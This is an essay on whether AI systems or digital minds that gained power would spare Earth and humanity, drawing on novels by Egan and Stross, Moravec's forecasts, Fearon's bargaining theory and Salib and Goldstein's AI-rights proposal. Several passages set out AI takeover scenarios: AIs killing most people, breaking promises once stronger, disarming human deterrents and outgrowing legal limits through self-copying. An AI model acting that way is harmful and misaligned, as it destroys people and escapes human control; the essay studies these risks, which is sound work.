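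The early competition for rock is the biggest problem for Greenblatt's view. He makes exceptions for impatient AIs and for rivals who can't coordinate and would lose a substantial share of their resources by sparing humans. Sparing humans takes a billionth of the AIs' resources only over the very long run, when they can reach other galaxies. In the first decades, Earth is half the nearby rock, and a party that expects its rivals to grab it can't wait for resources from other galaxies.

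If misaligned AIs took over, Greenblatt would expect about half of living people to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, though these figures are guesses from notes he calls "pretty low-effort". A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* also thinks the chance that a takeover kills billions is closer to 50 per cent than to 99. Both estimates assume that humans have lost control. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thinks that people who kept control would probably leave the Sun alone, because most would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies.

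### What evidence could decide it

Some of the disagreement is about engineering, and researchers could settle it without building a swarm. If they found that the best computers run short of energy long before they run short of matter, Earth's rock would be worth much less, and digital minds could spare the planet by doing little more than keeping its light and temperature steady. If memory were the limit, Stross's posthumans would have a lasting reason to take Earth.

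Astronomers can look for civilizations that have captured their star's light, since a Dyson sphere would glow in the infrared. Loeb (2023), in *Interstellar Objects From Broken Dyson Spheres*, notes that searches have found only natural dust. This is weak support for Egan, because the sky would look the same whether other civilizations were content with little or had never existed. Loeb also calculates that neglected spheres would break up within billions of years, so old ones could have vanished. Finding even one star with a swarm around it and a sunlit, living planet inside would be far better evidence that a civilization had chosen to spare a planet.

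Experiments on AI systems could test whether slight concern for something survives when protecting it takes resources the system could use for its own goal. Researchers could give a system a goal and a small, unrelated thing to protect, then increase the total resources at stake while keeping the share needed for protection at the same tiny fraction. If the system stopped protecting the thing as the absolute amount grew, that kind of concern would not save Earth. Researchers would also have to test several systems competing for the same resources, because a system that protects the thing when it has no rivals may give it up as soon as it starts to fall behind. Even if the systems kept protecting it, that would be limited evidence about far more capable minds.

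## Whether a promise to leave Earth alone could last

Digital minds that have no use for Earth today might want its rock or sunlight in a thousand years. A promise is supposed to protect the humans when that happens, but the humans may have no way to punish anyone who breaks it. States have always faced a similar problem, because no court can force them to keep their promises to one another.

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when war destroys things that both sides want. In principle, they could nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He found two reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach one. They may bluff about their strength to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Or they may reject a settlement that suits them both because one side will later have a reason to break it.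 This is called the commitment problem.

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. Repeated dealings tend to keep a shopkeeper honest, because he loses the business of customers he cheats. Repetition doesn't help the gunslingers, because once one kills the other, the victim can't retaliate.

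### A bargain that both sides want and neither can rely on

Suppose humans and digital minds both want control of the solar system, including Earth. Control is worth 1 per period, and each period counts for a tenth less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. Humans now have a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce their total by 1, whether they win or lose. By the next period, the digital minds will have multiplied and built more machines, and the humans' chance of winning will have fallen to 5%.

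| What happens | Worth to the humans |
|---|---|
| They fight now | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| They wait and fight next period (as valued then) | 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 |
| They control everything for one period and nothing afterwards | 1 |
| Both sides share control equally for ever | 5 |

A war next period would have a negative value for the humans, so nobody would believe their threat to start one, and they could demand nothing from then on. The humans attack now because fighting is worth 4 to them, while the digital minds can credibly offer at most full control for the current period, which is worth 1.

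If the digital minds would also lose 1 in a war, each side would get 4 from fighting and 5 from an equal split, so both would do better to share. But both can already foresee that once the humans were weak, the digital minds would gain by taking the humans' half.

Fearon stresses that the weakening side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack later. This can happen even if neither side is unusually greedy or misreads the other's intentions.

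A slower decline would remove the reason for war. If the humans' chance of winning fell by six percentage points a period, the digital minds could always offer them enough control in the present to make waiting better than fighting. But after seven periods, the humans would be too weak to demand anything and would lose Earth without a war.

An Earth reserve makes the problem worse because humans who keep only Earth give up nearly all the solar system's energy and matter, which will make the other side too strong to hold to the bargain. Fearon points out that territory is often a source of military power, so a state that gives some away may be unable to resist the next demand. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns didn't trust him to stop there. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted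 to avoid. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind the different commitment problems that Fearon describes.

The humans may also be divided when they most need to bargain together. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any of them succeeds.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

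A war might ruin both sides. If the humans would lose more than 4 by fighting, they would do better to accept one good period. This would prevent a first strike by the humans but wouldn't protect them afterwards. To be protected, they would need to be able to hurt the digital minds later, even in a war they were sure to lose, and the digital minds would have to believe they would do it. MacLeod's armed humans avoid this problem by trying never to become the weaker side. Fearon notes that a rising power may also have a reason to give away or limit some of its new strength, because this can save it from an attack. It would have to do so while the other side could still attack.

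An outside enforcer could solve the problem, since the humans could sign while they were strong and rely on the enforcer when they were weak. But the enforcer would have to be stronger than the digital minds, and the humans would then depend on its promise instead.

In the worked case, peace would be as good as war for the humans only if the digital minds left them a third of the control in every later period. That share is worth 3, on top of the 1 the humans get from the first period. A party that can demand nothing gets nothing in this case, but moral motives could change the result completely. Egan's gleisners, for example, leave Earth to people who have no means of threatening them.

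That would be very generous if both sides wanted the same things, but they may not. Suppose keeping Earth is worth 0.8 a period to humans, whoever has the rest of the solar system. Keeping it forever is then worth 8 to them, twice as much as fighting for everything. Earth may be worth very little to the digital minds, at least once they can reach plenty of other material. The digital minds would then need only a slight reason to keep the bargain, as long as they always had one.

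### A promise 741,000 years old

When *Diaspora* opens, the polises' clock reads 23,387,025,000,000 tau, or citizen-seconds. The citizens have therefore had time for about 741,000 years of experience in 910 calendar years.

The gleisners live at human pace, so if they made their promise after the clock started in 2065, it is at most 910 years old to them, about as old as an early twelfth-century charter is to a reader in 2026. A citizen who had run at full speed since 2065 would have experienced more than twice as many years as *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the citizens made their own promise near the start, they have had to keep it for that long.

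It isn't obvious what it would mean to hold anyone to a promise that old. Some of the people who made it may still be alive, and people are normally bound by promises they made themselves. But the longest promises that humans keep in person, such as marriage vows, last about sixty years, and this one has lasted more than ten thousand times as long. The citizens might remember the promise as a fact about their early history without feeling that they had agreed to it.

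A better reason to hold them to the promise is that they still have what they got in exchange. Countries observe treaties whose signers died long ago, because the countries still exist and still benefit. If the gleisners received the asteroid belt in return for leaving Earth alone, people on Earth can fairly ask whoever holds the belt now to keep the bargain. The fleshers have also built their lives around that bargain. International law allows a state to withdraw from some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances, but not from one that fixes a boundary.

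The two sides could renew the promise once each human generation, so that somebody alive had always agreed to it. Citizens running at full speed would experience 20,000 years between renewals. The renewals would keep the two sides in contact, but also give the stronger side a regular chance to ask for better terms.

### When the promisers change

Fearon assumes that motives never change, to show that promises can fail even then. Egan's citizens, most of whom have no gender and take the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis", can rewrite their motives. After the Lacerta burst, Inoshiro installs an "outlook" that ends ver concern for the physical world. Arguments about the fleshers played no part in this change and cannot reverse it.

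Inoshiro would still keep a promise to stay off Earth, since ve has less reason than ever to go there, but ve would probably ignore a call for help. A citizen who installed a passion for gardening planets would always be ready to help Earth but unable to leave it alone.

Hermann, another citizen, joined the polises in the original twenty-first-century migration and has since reinvented vis personality so often that ve calls verself vis own great-great-grandchild. If Hermann had promised something to the people who stayed behind, ve could now say that a distant ancestor had made the promise. Anyone could try to escape an old promise this way, much as one version of Amber in *Accelerando* escapes her debts by stripping away parts of her personality.

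The two sides could avoid this question by attaching the duty to property instead of to a person. A right of way across a field binds whoever buys the field. Similarly, a duty to leave Earth alone could come with every mining claim in the asteroid belt and every licence to run a polis, so that nobody could escape it by becoming someone else. This would still require a legal system that the owners obeyed.

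### Values fixed in advance

Digital minds could try to build the promise into their successors. Egan describes a map of the code from which Konishi's new citizens grow. Some parts are the same in every citizen because only one instruction there produces a working mind. Other parts affect temperament or taste and can vary safely. A founder who wanted to protect Earth could try to put respect for fleshers among the parts that never vary.

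But the software that creates Konishi's citizens gives each orphan a thousand untried instructions, because a population that never changed would risk stagnation. One of those instructions might eventually weaken a citizen's respect for fleshers, and nobody could then repair the citizen without its consent. A citizen could also weaken that respect later by installing an outlook, as Inoshiro does.

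Konishi's founders could perhaps have protected Earth by giving citizens no means of sending machines there, and built this restriction into the polis as deeply as the rule against altering citizens. But a citizen who disliked the restriction could move to a polis without it. The people on Earth also couldn't read the code, so they would have to trust that the restriction existed.

A rule that nobody can change may be the wrong rule. If Konishi's founders had made it impossible to visit the fleshers without an invitation, Yatima and Inoshiro could not have gone to Atlanta to warn them.

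### Shared law and property

Digital minds would probably want some law, if only to stop them from taking one another's hardware. Humans might be safer if the same law covered their title to Earth. A blog post by RNWY makes a similar argument, which it credits to Assadi: if a group of superhuman AIs dispossessed the humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be next.

History gives this argument some support. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized everything they owned. Foreigners who had lent them money couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with anyone in Portugal. The Inquisition continued the seizures anyway. Digital minds could also reassure one another by ruling that only software can own property, since that rule would exclude only humans.

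Salib and Goldstein also discuss foreign companies and immigrants, whose property is usually safe although they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them into ruin, because that would destroy the trade that makes their presence worthwhile. Humans under digital law would be in a similar position. They couldn't vote, and their property would be safe for as long as somebody valued their business.

### Contracts that make both sides richer

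Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, focus mainly on an earlier stage, when humans still make the laws and AIs are just becoming able to threaten humans. They propose letting such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They don't expect much from a contract not to attack each other, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no working court and perhaps nobody left to bring a case.

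Salib and Goldstein expect more from ordinary trade. In their model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent scores 5,000 and the victim scores nothing. If both attack, each scores 1,000, and if neither does, each scores 3,000. Each side therefore scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein then add small deals, such as exchanging computing time for a vaccine, that are worth 3 to each side. An attack can happen only once, but the deals can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained more than an attack would have brought.

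The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on great patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals. But if each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. A digital citizen who made one deal a day with a human would experience more than two years between deals. With these payoffs, trade would beat attack only if the citizen discounted the future by less than 0.03 per cent per experienced year.

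Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is better than people at every job. It may still hire people to look after its servers, because a robot would take up computing time that the AI could use to find primes. This works if the AI is short of chips, which humans can live without. If it is short of energy, it does better to take the power supply that humans need and let them starve. Humans could also sell raw materials until those ran out, but if they sold Earth's rock, they would be selling the planet that had been reserved for them.

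The proposal would do little for Earth in either novel, because Stross's humans have nothing of value to trade in Economics 2.0 and Egan's citizens want almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can't restrain a mind that needs no help and has nothing to fear from a war. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, because AIs could use such rights to outgrow the arrangement. The minds in a digital civilization as large as Egan's or Stross's have presumably been copying themselves for a long time, so denying them that right would come too late.

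Some scholars of international relations doubt that law restrains the strong when there is no authority above them. Salib and Goldstein reply that human law already governs AI companies, judges and the police, so changing the law would change what they do. This is a good reply while humans run the courts, but it doesn't help once digital minds live beyond the courts' reach.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these were all people who could hurt one another and who thought at the same speed, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a partner who has become far stronger would behave.

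In case trade isn't enough, Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. Humans could manage without those chips much more easily than AIs could. The device would have to work automatically, because AIs that thought hundreds of times faster than people could disarm it before people decided how to respond. It would no longer threaten the AIs once they had chip factories elsewhere.

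### A right to leave

If nothing can make the promise last, humans could ask for help to leave when it fails. Digital minds could grant this more easily than a whole planet, and it may suit those that want Earth for themselves. In *Diaspora*, a citizen who dislikes one polis can move to another, but the only other home offered to biological people is software, which requires them to give up their bodies.

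A right to leave is therefore of little use unless people have somewhere to go where they can live as they do now, and enough ships and time to get there. Amber's followers in *Accelerando* have enough ships and time only because they are willing to travel as uploads.

A right to move to another home can also weaken the promise. A landlord who has offered his tenants another flat finds it easier to evict them, and digital minds who had built a second home for humans might feel free to take Earth. Humans would be safer under an agreement in which an offer to move them never ended their claim to Earth.

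### What a full guarantee would have to cover

A promise to leave Earth alone would have to cover more than landings and mines. It would have to protect Earth's sunlight and temperature, which digital minds could ruin without touching the planet, and forbid uploading people without their consent. It would also have to bind copies, successors and newcomers that had never signed it.

Digital minds must have a duty to rescue people on Earth, and that duty would need to start long before any emergency, with the regular contact and shelters that Egan's fleshers lacked. It would also need limits, because otherwise a guardian could decide that people needed rescuing from their own bodies. If people can refuse help, some will die in disasters that digital minds could have saved them from.

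A digital assembly could debate an amendment to the law for two years of its own time and pass it within a day on Earth, so any amendment should require many calendar years of notice and the consent of the people it affects. Amendments should still be possible, because later generations on Earth may want terms that the first one rejected.

A right to leave Earth has to include a destination, transport and enough time to go, and there should be no penalty for staying. People who leave should be able to come back, and parents who stay shouldn't be able to give up their children's right to go. A second home with air, soil and working farms could take generations to build, so the humans would have to ask for it while they still had something to bargain with.

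## What forecasters and AI strategists took from the stories

Four years before *Diaspora* came out, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a plan for keeping Earth for humans. It covered taxes, policing, emigration and the vote. Stross later named Moravec in *Accelerando* and used his phrase "mind children", so some of the ideas that forecasters took from fiction had first come from a forecaster.

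### Moravec's retirement plan

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that economic competition would lead within decades to machines far more intelligent than people. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he worked out what would then happen to people, and he expected robots to reason like humans by about 2040.

Moravec's plan starts from the problem of how people would earn money once robots run the farms and factories. People could earn a living only by serving one another, but they would still have to buy food and goods from the robot firms. Since robots don't buy services such as concerts and haircuts, that money would never come back. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still receive dividends, and everyone else would have to live by pleasing them, much as tradesmen once lived off a local lord. Moravec expected the majority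 to vote for a better arrangement.

He proposed taxing the robot firms to fund pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. This would keep the firms interested in people. Suppose two firms each pay 100 in tax and the government gives the 200 to the public. If people spend 120 at one firm and 80 at the other, the second firm can't pay its next tax bill unless it invents something they like better. The firms need human customers to earn money for the tax, so a firm that the government can't tax doesn't need them.

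The pensioners couldn't set the tax as high as they liked. Moravec expected people to live in many small, self-governing tribes, and a tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its firms away.

Only humans would vote, and Moravec had few qualms about this because engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving. They would also build laws, including human rights and limits on monopoly, into each firm's motives so that it would not want to cheat. Firms that grew too large would have to split. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding firms jointly boycott an outlaw firm or use force against it. Moravec thought these clauses might one day have to cover the defence of the whole planet.

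This combines two of the guarantees that novelists use, law and a guardian, and divides the guardian's job among rivals so that no single machine holds all the power. But Moravec also expected firms to build ever more accurate models of their customers' minds and to steer them as adults steer toddlers. Since the customers are also the voters, a firm that could sell them anything could presumably persuade them to vote for a tax cut.

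Moravec proposed a rule for who counts as human enough to stay on Earth. People there could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy, altered so that it preferred to stay.

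He called these emigrants Exes and expected former company divisions to join them in space. Taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push firms to do their research there. If the parent firm then went bankrupt, its space division would carry on with no owner, no taxes to pay and no reason to keep its built-in laws. The competition that makes firms serve humans would also bankrupt some of them, so the plan would keep releasing machines with no obligation to humans.

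One reason Moravec gave for trusting the Exes was that they would live indefinitely and remember billions of past dealings, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. But this would protect only those the Exes wanted as partners, who might not include pensioners on Earth. He also wrote that anything in space that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that people who waited too long on Earth before becoming Exes could expect the same.

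Two years later the science fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed him about the plan for *Wired*. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, Moravec called the orphaned space divisions "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They would turn all the matter and sunlight within reach into thinking machinery, and would eventually be tempted to use Earth too. When Platt objected that the system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said of the later stage, though he expected the takeover to be quick and painless.

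He took comfort in the idea that the machines would be interested in their ancestors and could re-create human civilization as a simulation using few resources. He gave his whole projection at least a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

Moravec is a source for the idea that taxes and law could protect humans on Earth, but he expected the protection to fail. In his later book *Robot* (1999), according to The Futurist's review *Robots* (1999), people would own the robot corporations only in name and might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

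### Bradbury's shells

The computers that darken Earth's sky in *Accelerando* are Matrioshka brains, an idea proposed by the computer scientist Robert Bradbury. In 1997 futurists were discussing "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a giant planet. Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain as an alternative, and by July 1999 he had described it in a manuscript.

*M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a mailing-list post from the same month, argues for surrounding a star with nested shells of computers. A single shell would use about 30 per cent of the star's power, while nested shells might use 80 or 90 per cent. The whole structure would have at least a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of the human population.

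These figures suggest that nearly all the gain comes from surrounding the star, and that nesting the shells adds only about a factor of three. A builder who left out the cool outer shells and their large radiators could save a great deal of rock and still have hundreds of trillions of times humanity's capacity. But the abstract of Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) presents such brains as an inevitable stage for any civilization with enough time. If that were right, sparing Earth's matter would mean resisting the normal course of development.

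In *Accelerando*, Stross took the layered shells from Bradbury and made them out of computers the size of rice grains. The novel's self-owning companies, which compete in space and devour whatever falls behind, closely resemble Moravec's Exes. But Stross left out the parts of Moravec's plan that were meant to protect people. His novel has no tax on the machines to pay human pensions and no rule that people must leave Earth to become something more than human.

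He also used very different numbers. Moravec estimated that a human brain does ten trillion operations a second, or ten million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Stross's narrator gives nine billion people a combined 10²⁸ MIPS, or about 10¹⁸ each, a hundred billion times Moravec's figure. In the novel's third chapter, the number of microprocessors per person doubles every fourteen months. If computing power grew at that rate, it would take about 43 years to get from Moravec's estimate to Stross's. A forecaster who took dates from the novel's figures would first need a reason to prefer Stross's estimate.

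### One forecast counted twice

A physicist, a computer scientist and a novelist have all pictured a civilization taking its planets apart to surround its sun, but a strategist who cites all three is not citing independent sources. The novelist had read the other two, and the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 proposal was inspired by Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), according to the blog review *Accelerando II*. The computer scientist, Bradbury, wrote that engineering on this scale has its roots in science fiction.

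A simple example shows how far a reader can go wrong by counting a repeated idea as independent evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that digital minds would dismantle the inner planets, which is odds of one to four. After reading Bradbury's paper, she doubles the odds to one to two, or 33 per cent. If she then reads *Accelerando* and doubles them again, she reaches 50 per cent. But if Stross only repeated Bradbury on this point, she should have stayed at 33 per cent.

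The stories also tend to assume that a civilization advances by using more energy. The Russian astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations this way, by whether they use a planet's worth of energy, a star's or a galaxy's. *Accelerando II* compares his scale to the Soviet habit of making more and more steel without asking what it was for, and observes that Stross built on the assumption instead of challenging it. Egan did question it, and the citizens of his polises have no use for a star's worth of energy.

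The reviewer picked up *Accelerando* after hearing an interview in which Vernor Vinge praised it as one of the few works of fiction that tried to see past the singularity. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had popularized the idea of the singularity, so he was partly praising the development of his own idea.

Stross did add ideas that the forecasters lacked, such as the debt that follows a traveller home and the market that ordinary minds can't enter. These ideas deserve attention for the reasoning behind them, not because Bradbury described the same shells.

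### Readers who say the book stayed with them

The most direct evidence of influence is a reader who says that a novel changed their thinking. In May 2026 a user called scottgal, writing on a network of linked social media sites, described *Accelerando* as a foundational book for the present "AI hysteria" and admitted to reading it far too many times. Another person in the exchange recalled the founder of a newly funded AI start-up saying with a straight face how exciting it was to see the beginnings of *Accelerando* coming true.

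The story about the founder is second-hand and a couple of years old. It includes no name, and the person telling it wasn't sure of the exact words. Even if every detail is right, it shows only that a founder liked the comparison, not that the company exists because of the book.

A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about advanced AI write, thought that fiction like Stross's had helped create pockets of near-messianic believers in the singularity in the 2000s. He suspected this was one reason Stross stopped writing such books. He didn't name any of these believers, and they and the books may both have come from the same mailing lists and magazines.

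None of these readers mentions a forecast, investment or policy that would have been different without the novel. They describe something closer to an influence on mood and vocabulary. That can still matter, because a founder who thinks of the future as a story already under way may spend less time asking whether to bring that future about.

### A novel as a test of someone else's strategy

A strategist can also use a novel to make a point without having learned anything from it. The fullest example is the LessWrong post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, which was online by October 2025. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The post addresses people who expect a gradual takeoff, with many competing powers, good defensive technology and a roughly normal economy throughout.

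The post criticizes such people for usually picturing only the early years, when events still make sense to humans. It calls for a detailed story that starts from their assumptions and continues past those years, and names *Accelerando* as the closest available example. The post's author thinks this kind of world is unlikely, and considers the novel about as optimistic as a coherent version of it could be.

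Stross's novel can be used to challenge the strategy of keeping humans safe through a balance of power. Anyone who favors that strategy has to explain where the story goes wrong. They might argue that the machines' economy would still need human work, or that somebody would establish a right to Earth while humans still had influence. The answer would improve the strategy even if nothing in the book ever happened.

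In a postscript to the post that Stross later answered, the writer doubts that humans would survive even as well as they do in the book, because a single posthuman that wanted all available matter would threaten even refugees around the dimmest star. The writer adds that once all matter has an owner and nothing limits copying, the population should grow until everyone lives at subsistence, an argument associated with the economist Robin Hanson.

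The discussion then turned to why Stross's posthumans leave the refugees alone. One reader recalled that the posthumans stay near the Sun because their economy there changes so fast that a trader who left for even a moment would come back ruined, and a probe sent to another star would arrive after the market had changed a billion times.

The same reader was unconvinced and argued that somebody who cares only about the next second can still value a distant star, because she can sell her claim to it a second later to a buyer who will do the same. The post's author also wondered why there were no pilgrims who would rather rule an empty star system than live in the slums of this one.

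None of them drew the consequence for Earth. The assumption that minds will refuse to leave the Sun's neighbourhood protects the refugees around a distant brown dwarf, but it also makes Earth's rock more valuable, because those minds have to find all their matter nearby. Without that assumption, the refugees are in more danger, though some of the pressure on Earth may ease, at least from minds willing to travel.

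Heads of AI companies also cite novels, though often different ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, ended his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with a scene from Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, to argue that a decent society can win in the long run. Earlier in the essay, he said he would avoid the tone of science fiction, with its uploaded minds and space travel, because it stops people from taking the subject seriously. He used the novel to illustrate a conclusion he had already argued for on other grounds.

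### Scenarios that only look alike

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes something very close to an Earth reserve in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the book's "libertarian utopia" scenario, Earth has separate zones for machines, for machines and humans together, and for humans alone. The human zones exclude human-level AI and technologically enhanced people. The arrangement depends on legally enforced property rights.

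Tegmark's scenario differs from both novels, since Egan's fleshers live among heavily altered neighbours and Stross's humans don't securely own anything. It is closer to Moravec's plan, which also limits how far people can change themselves and still stay on Earth. But Moravec sends the powerful machines into space, while Tegmark's zones share a planet. That makes a breach easier, because the machines across the border use the same air and water.

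Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) resembles *Accelerando* in its economics. Copies of human minds do nearly all the work, their wages fall towards the cost of running them, and biological humans live as retirees on what they own. Hanson reached these conclusions by applying ordinary economics to cheap copying. Anyone who does the same is likely to predict falling wages, whether or not they have read Stross, so the similarity is little evidence of where either of them got the idea.

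*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. By 2035, machines have launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material to build rings of satellites around the Sun. Laboratories and data centres cover Earth, where a few engineered, human-like creatures watch the work and approve of it.

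The rings of satellites in *AI 2027* recall Bradbury and Stross, and its creatures recall Aldiss's zoo. But Stross's humans lose to competition over decades, while those in *AI 2027* die in a planned attack within a few years. The two accounts of how Earth is lost disagree about nearly every step except the last, so the similar satellites don't mean that *AI 2027* supports Stross's account.

Moravec's Exes also resemble Egan's gleisners, since both live in space and leave Earth to biological people. Moravec's essay came out four years before *Diaspora*, so Egan could have known it. He may also have reached the idea independently, since robots don't need air and space is a natural place to put them.

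### What the author says they missed

Stross has repeatedly told admirers that they have misunderstood him. In a comment on the LessWrong post, he repeated the grim reading from his crib sheet and pointed out that the narrator is Aineko, the superintelligent cat, and that the apparent survivors in the last chapter are simulations Aineko runs for its own purposes. The poster admitted having missed or forgotten this.

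The post cuts most of the family's adventures from the book and keeps the news bulletins, which read like neutral background. If Stross is right about the narrator, the bulletins come from a manipulative machine with an interest in how humans see events. One bulletin calls the change "the most inclusive revolution in the human condition since the discovery of speech". Pamela, who remembers people starving or being forced to convert, speaks in the scenes between the bulletins, so this kind of selection tends to leave her out.

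The bulletins do contain warnings. In the fifth chapter, machines have wrapped most of Earth's living things "in cotton wool" for future study, and the planet orbits through a dusty tunnel that still lets sunlight in. About two billion mostly unmodified people live among the wreckage and mistake what is happening for a collapse. By the eighth chapter the light is failing, so a strategist who stopped at the fifth might wrongly think Earth was a working reserve.

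Readers don't have to accept everything Stross says about the book. Little in the last chapter would tell ordinary readers that the survivors are simulations, and the writer of one careful summary missed it. Stross's own descriptions also vary. He told LessWrong readers that humans become mostly extinct. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, he wrote in May 2026 under the name cstross that by the end "our entire species is extinct", apart from simulations or memories held by something arguably not alive. Even so, nobody can fairly cite the novel as his prediction of a pleasant future.

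He posted this in a long thread about how well the book had aged. Some readers found it more plausible by the month, and one said that turning the inner solar system into computers sounded less and less far-fetched. Another answered that almost nothing in the book had come true except the uploaded lobsters' broken English, which resembled the output of early language models. Stross explained that he had written the first story in 1998, and he thought the direction of events was already obvious then.

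People who cite the novel as prophecy usually mean the early chapters, which feature wearable computers and companies run by software. Getting those right is some evidence that Stross understood the technology business of the 1990s. It is much weaker evidence of what a superintelligent economy would do with a planet, because he had nothing comparable to observe.

He isn't a reliable forecaster of the AI industry either. In the same LessWrong discussion he was "pretty certain" that the AI boom would burst within a few months, but it hadn't by October 2026. A reader had asked him to restate the prediction in testable terms, such as a fall in a particular share price.

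Stross also told LessWrong that belief in the singularity rebuilds Christianity without God. Moravec partly fits this description. Platt reports that Moravec grew up Catholic, rebelled as a teenager, and later found his ideas about resurrection not so different from those of early theologians. But whether posthumans would re-create the dead depends on what they could do and what they would want, not on where Moravec's belief came from.

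### How much weight a story can bear

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the main objection to treating fiction as evidence in 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who wanted to discuss advanced AI with him kept starting from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though the films were past cases to learn from. A storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in every detail, and can't spread probability over many outcomes or admit ignorance as a forecaster can. The added details make the chosen outcome feel more likely, even though they make it less likely.

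The more developments a plot depends on, the less likely the whole plot is. If it depends on ten independent developments and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. *Accelerando* depends on far more than ten. A reader who finds every chapter believable may still be far too confident in the whole story.

Stories about protected planets are also biased toward failure, because a guarantee that simply held would give a novelist little to write about. The agreement in Egan's novel lasts for centuries, but the book opens shortly before a disaster ruins the planet. Doctorow and Stross begin theirs just before a hearing on whether to demolish Earth. How often such arrangements fail in novels is therefore poor evidence of how often they would fail in reality.

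The bias can also run the other way, because an author needs somebody left to write about. The LessWrong post makes this point about *Accelerando*, whose author had to keep the story comprehensible to humans. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) goes further and changes the laws of physics to make its story possible. Its galaxy has zones, and superintelligence can exist only in the outer ones, so the human worlds are completely shielded from it. Most of the great minds leave lesser beings alone because those beings live where the minds can't function, and most of the minds last no more than a few decades. One reader of the post remarked that Vinge arranged his universe so that such minds gain nothing by taking everything.

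In a 2023 talk called *We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus*, Stross argued that technology billionaires grew up on science fiction and now treat it as a plan, although its writers were mostly trying to entertain people and earn a living. The title comes from a joke about a company that proudly builds the horror a novelist had invented as a warning. His complaint also covers optimistic novels, which leave out whatever would have slowed the plot, including most of what a real plan has to get right.

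Still, fiction makes writers be specific in ways that strategy papers often aren't. A novelist who takes seriously the claim that "property rights will protect humans" has to decide which court hears the case, how fast the judge thinks and what happens when the defendant makes a thousand copies of itself. Platt's interview with Moravec worked in much the same way. By repeatedly asking what would happen next, Platt got Moravec from describing a comfortable pension scheme to admitting that it was unstable.

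Comparing two stories can also bring out a disagreement that neither shows alone, in this case over how much hardware a dangerous mind needs. A commenter on the LessWrong post contrasted *Accelerando*, where superintelligence comes from a huge increase in computing hardware, with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where researchers accidentally run one dangerous program from an ancient archive. In the first case, humans could watch the hardware grow and might have years to bargain over Earth. In the second, they would have almost no warning, so they would need a guarantee before anyone ran the program. Another reader objected that Vinge's program also needs a region of space where powerful computing is possible, which makes the contrast less clean. Engineers can study the hardware question without either novel.

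A sensible way to use a story is to take out one mechanism, restate it without the characters and see whether it still works. Falling wages in *Accelerando* pass this test because the argument depends only on cheap copying and competition. The claim that nobody can join Economics 2.0 and stay human fails because it rests on what Sirhan says while he is trying to sell something. In *Diaspora*, the difficulty of believing a stranger's four-day warning passes, but the conclusion that people should have uploaded fails because it depends on Egan's choice to make the warning true.

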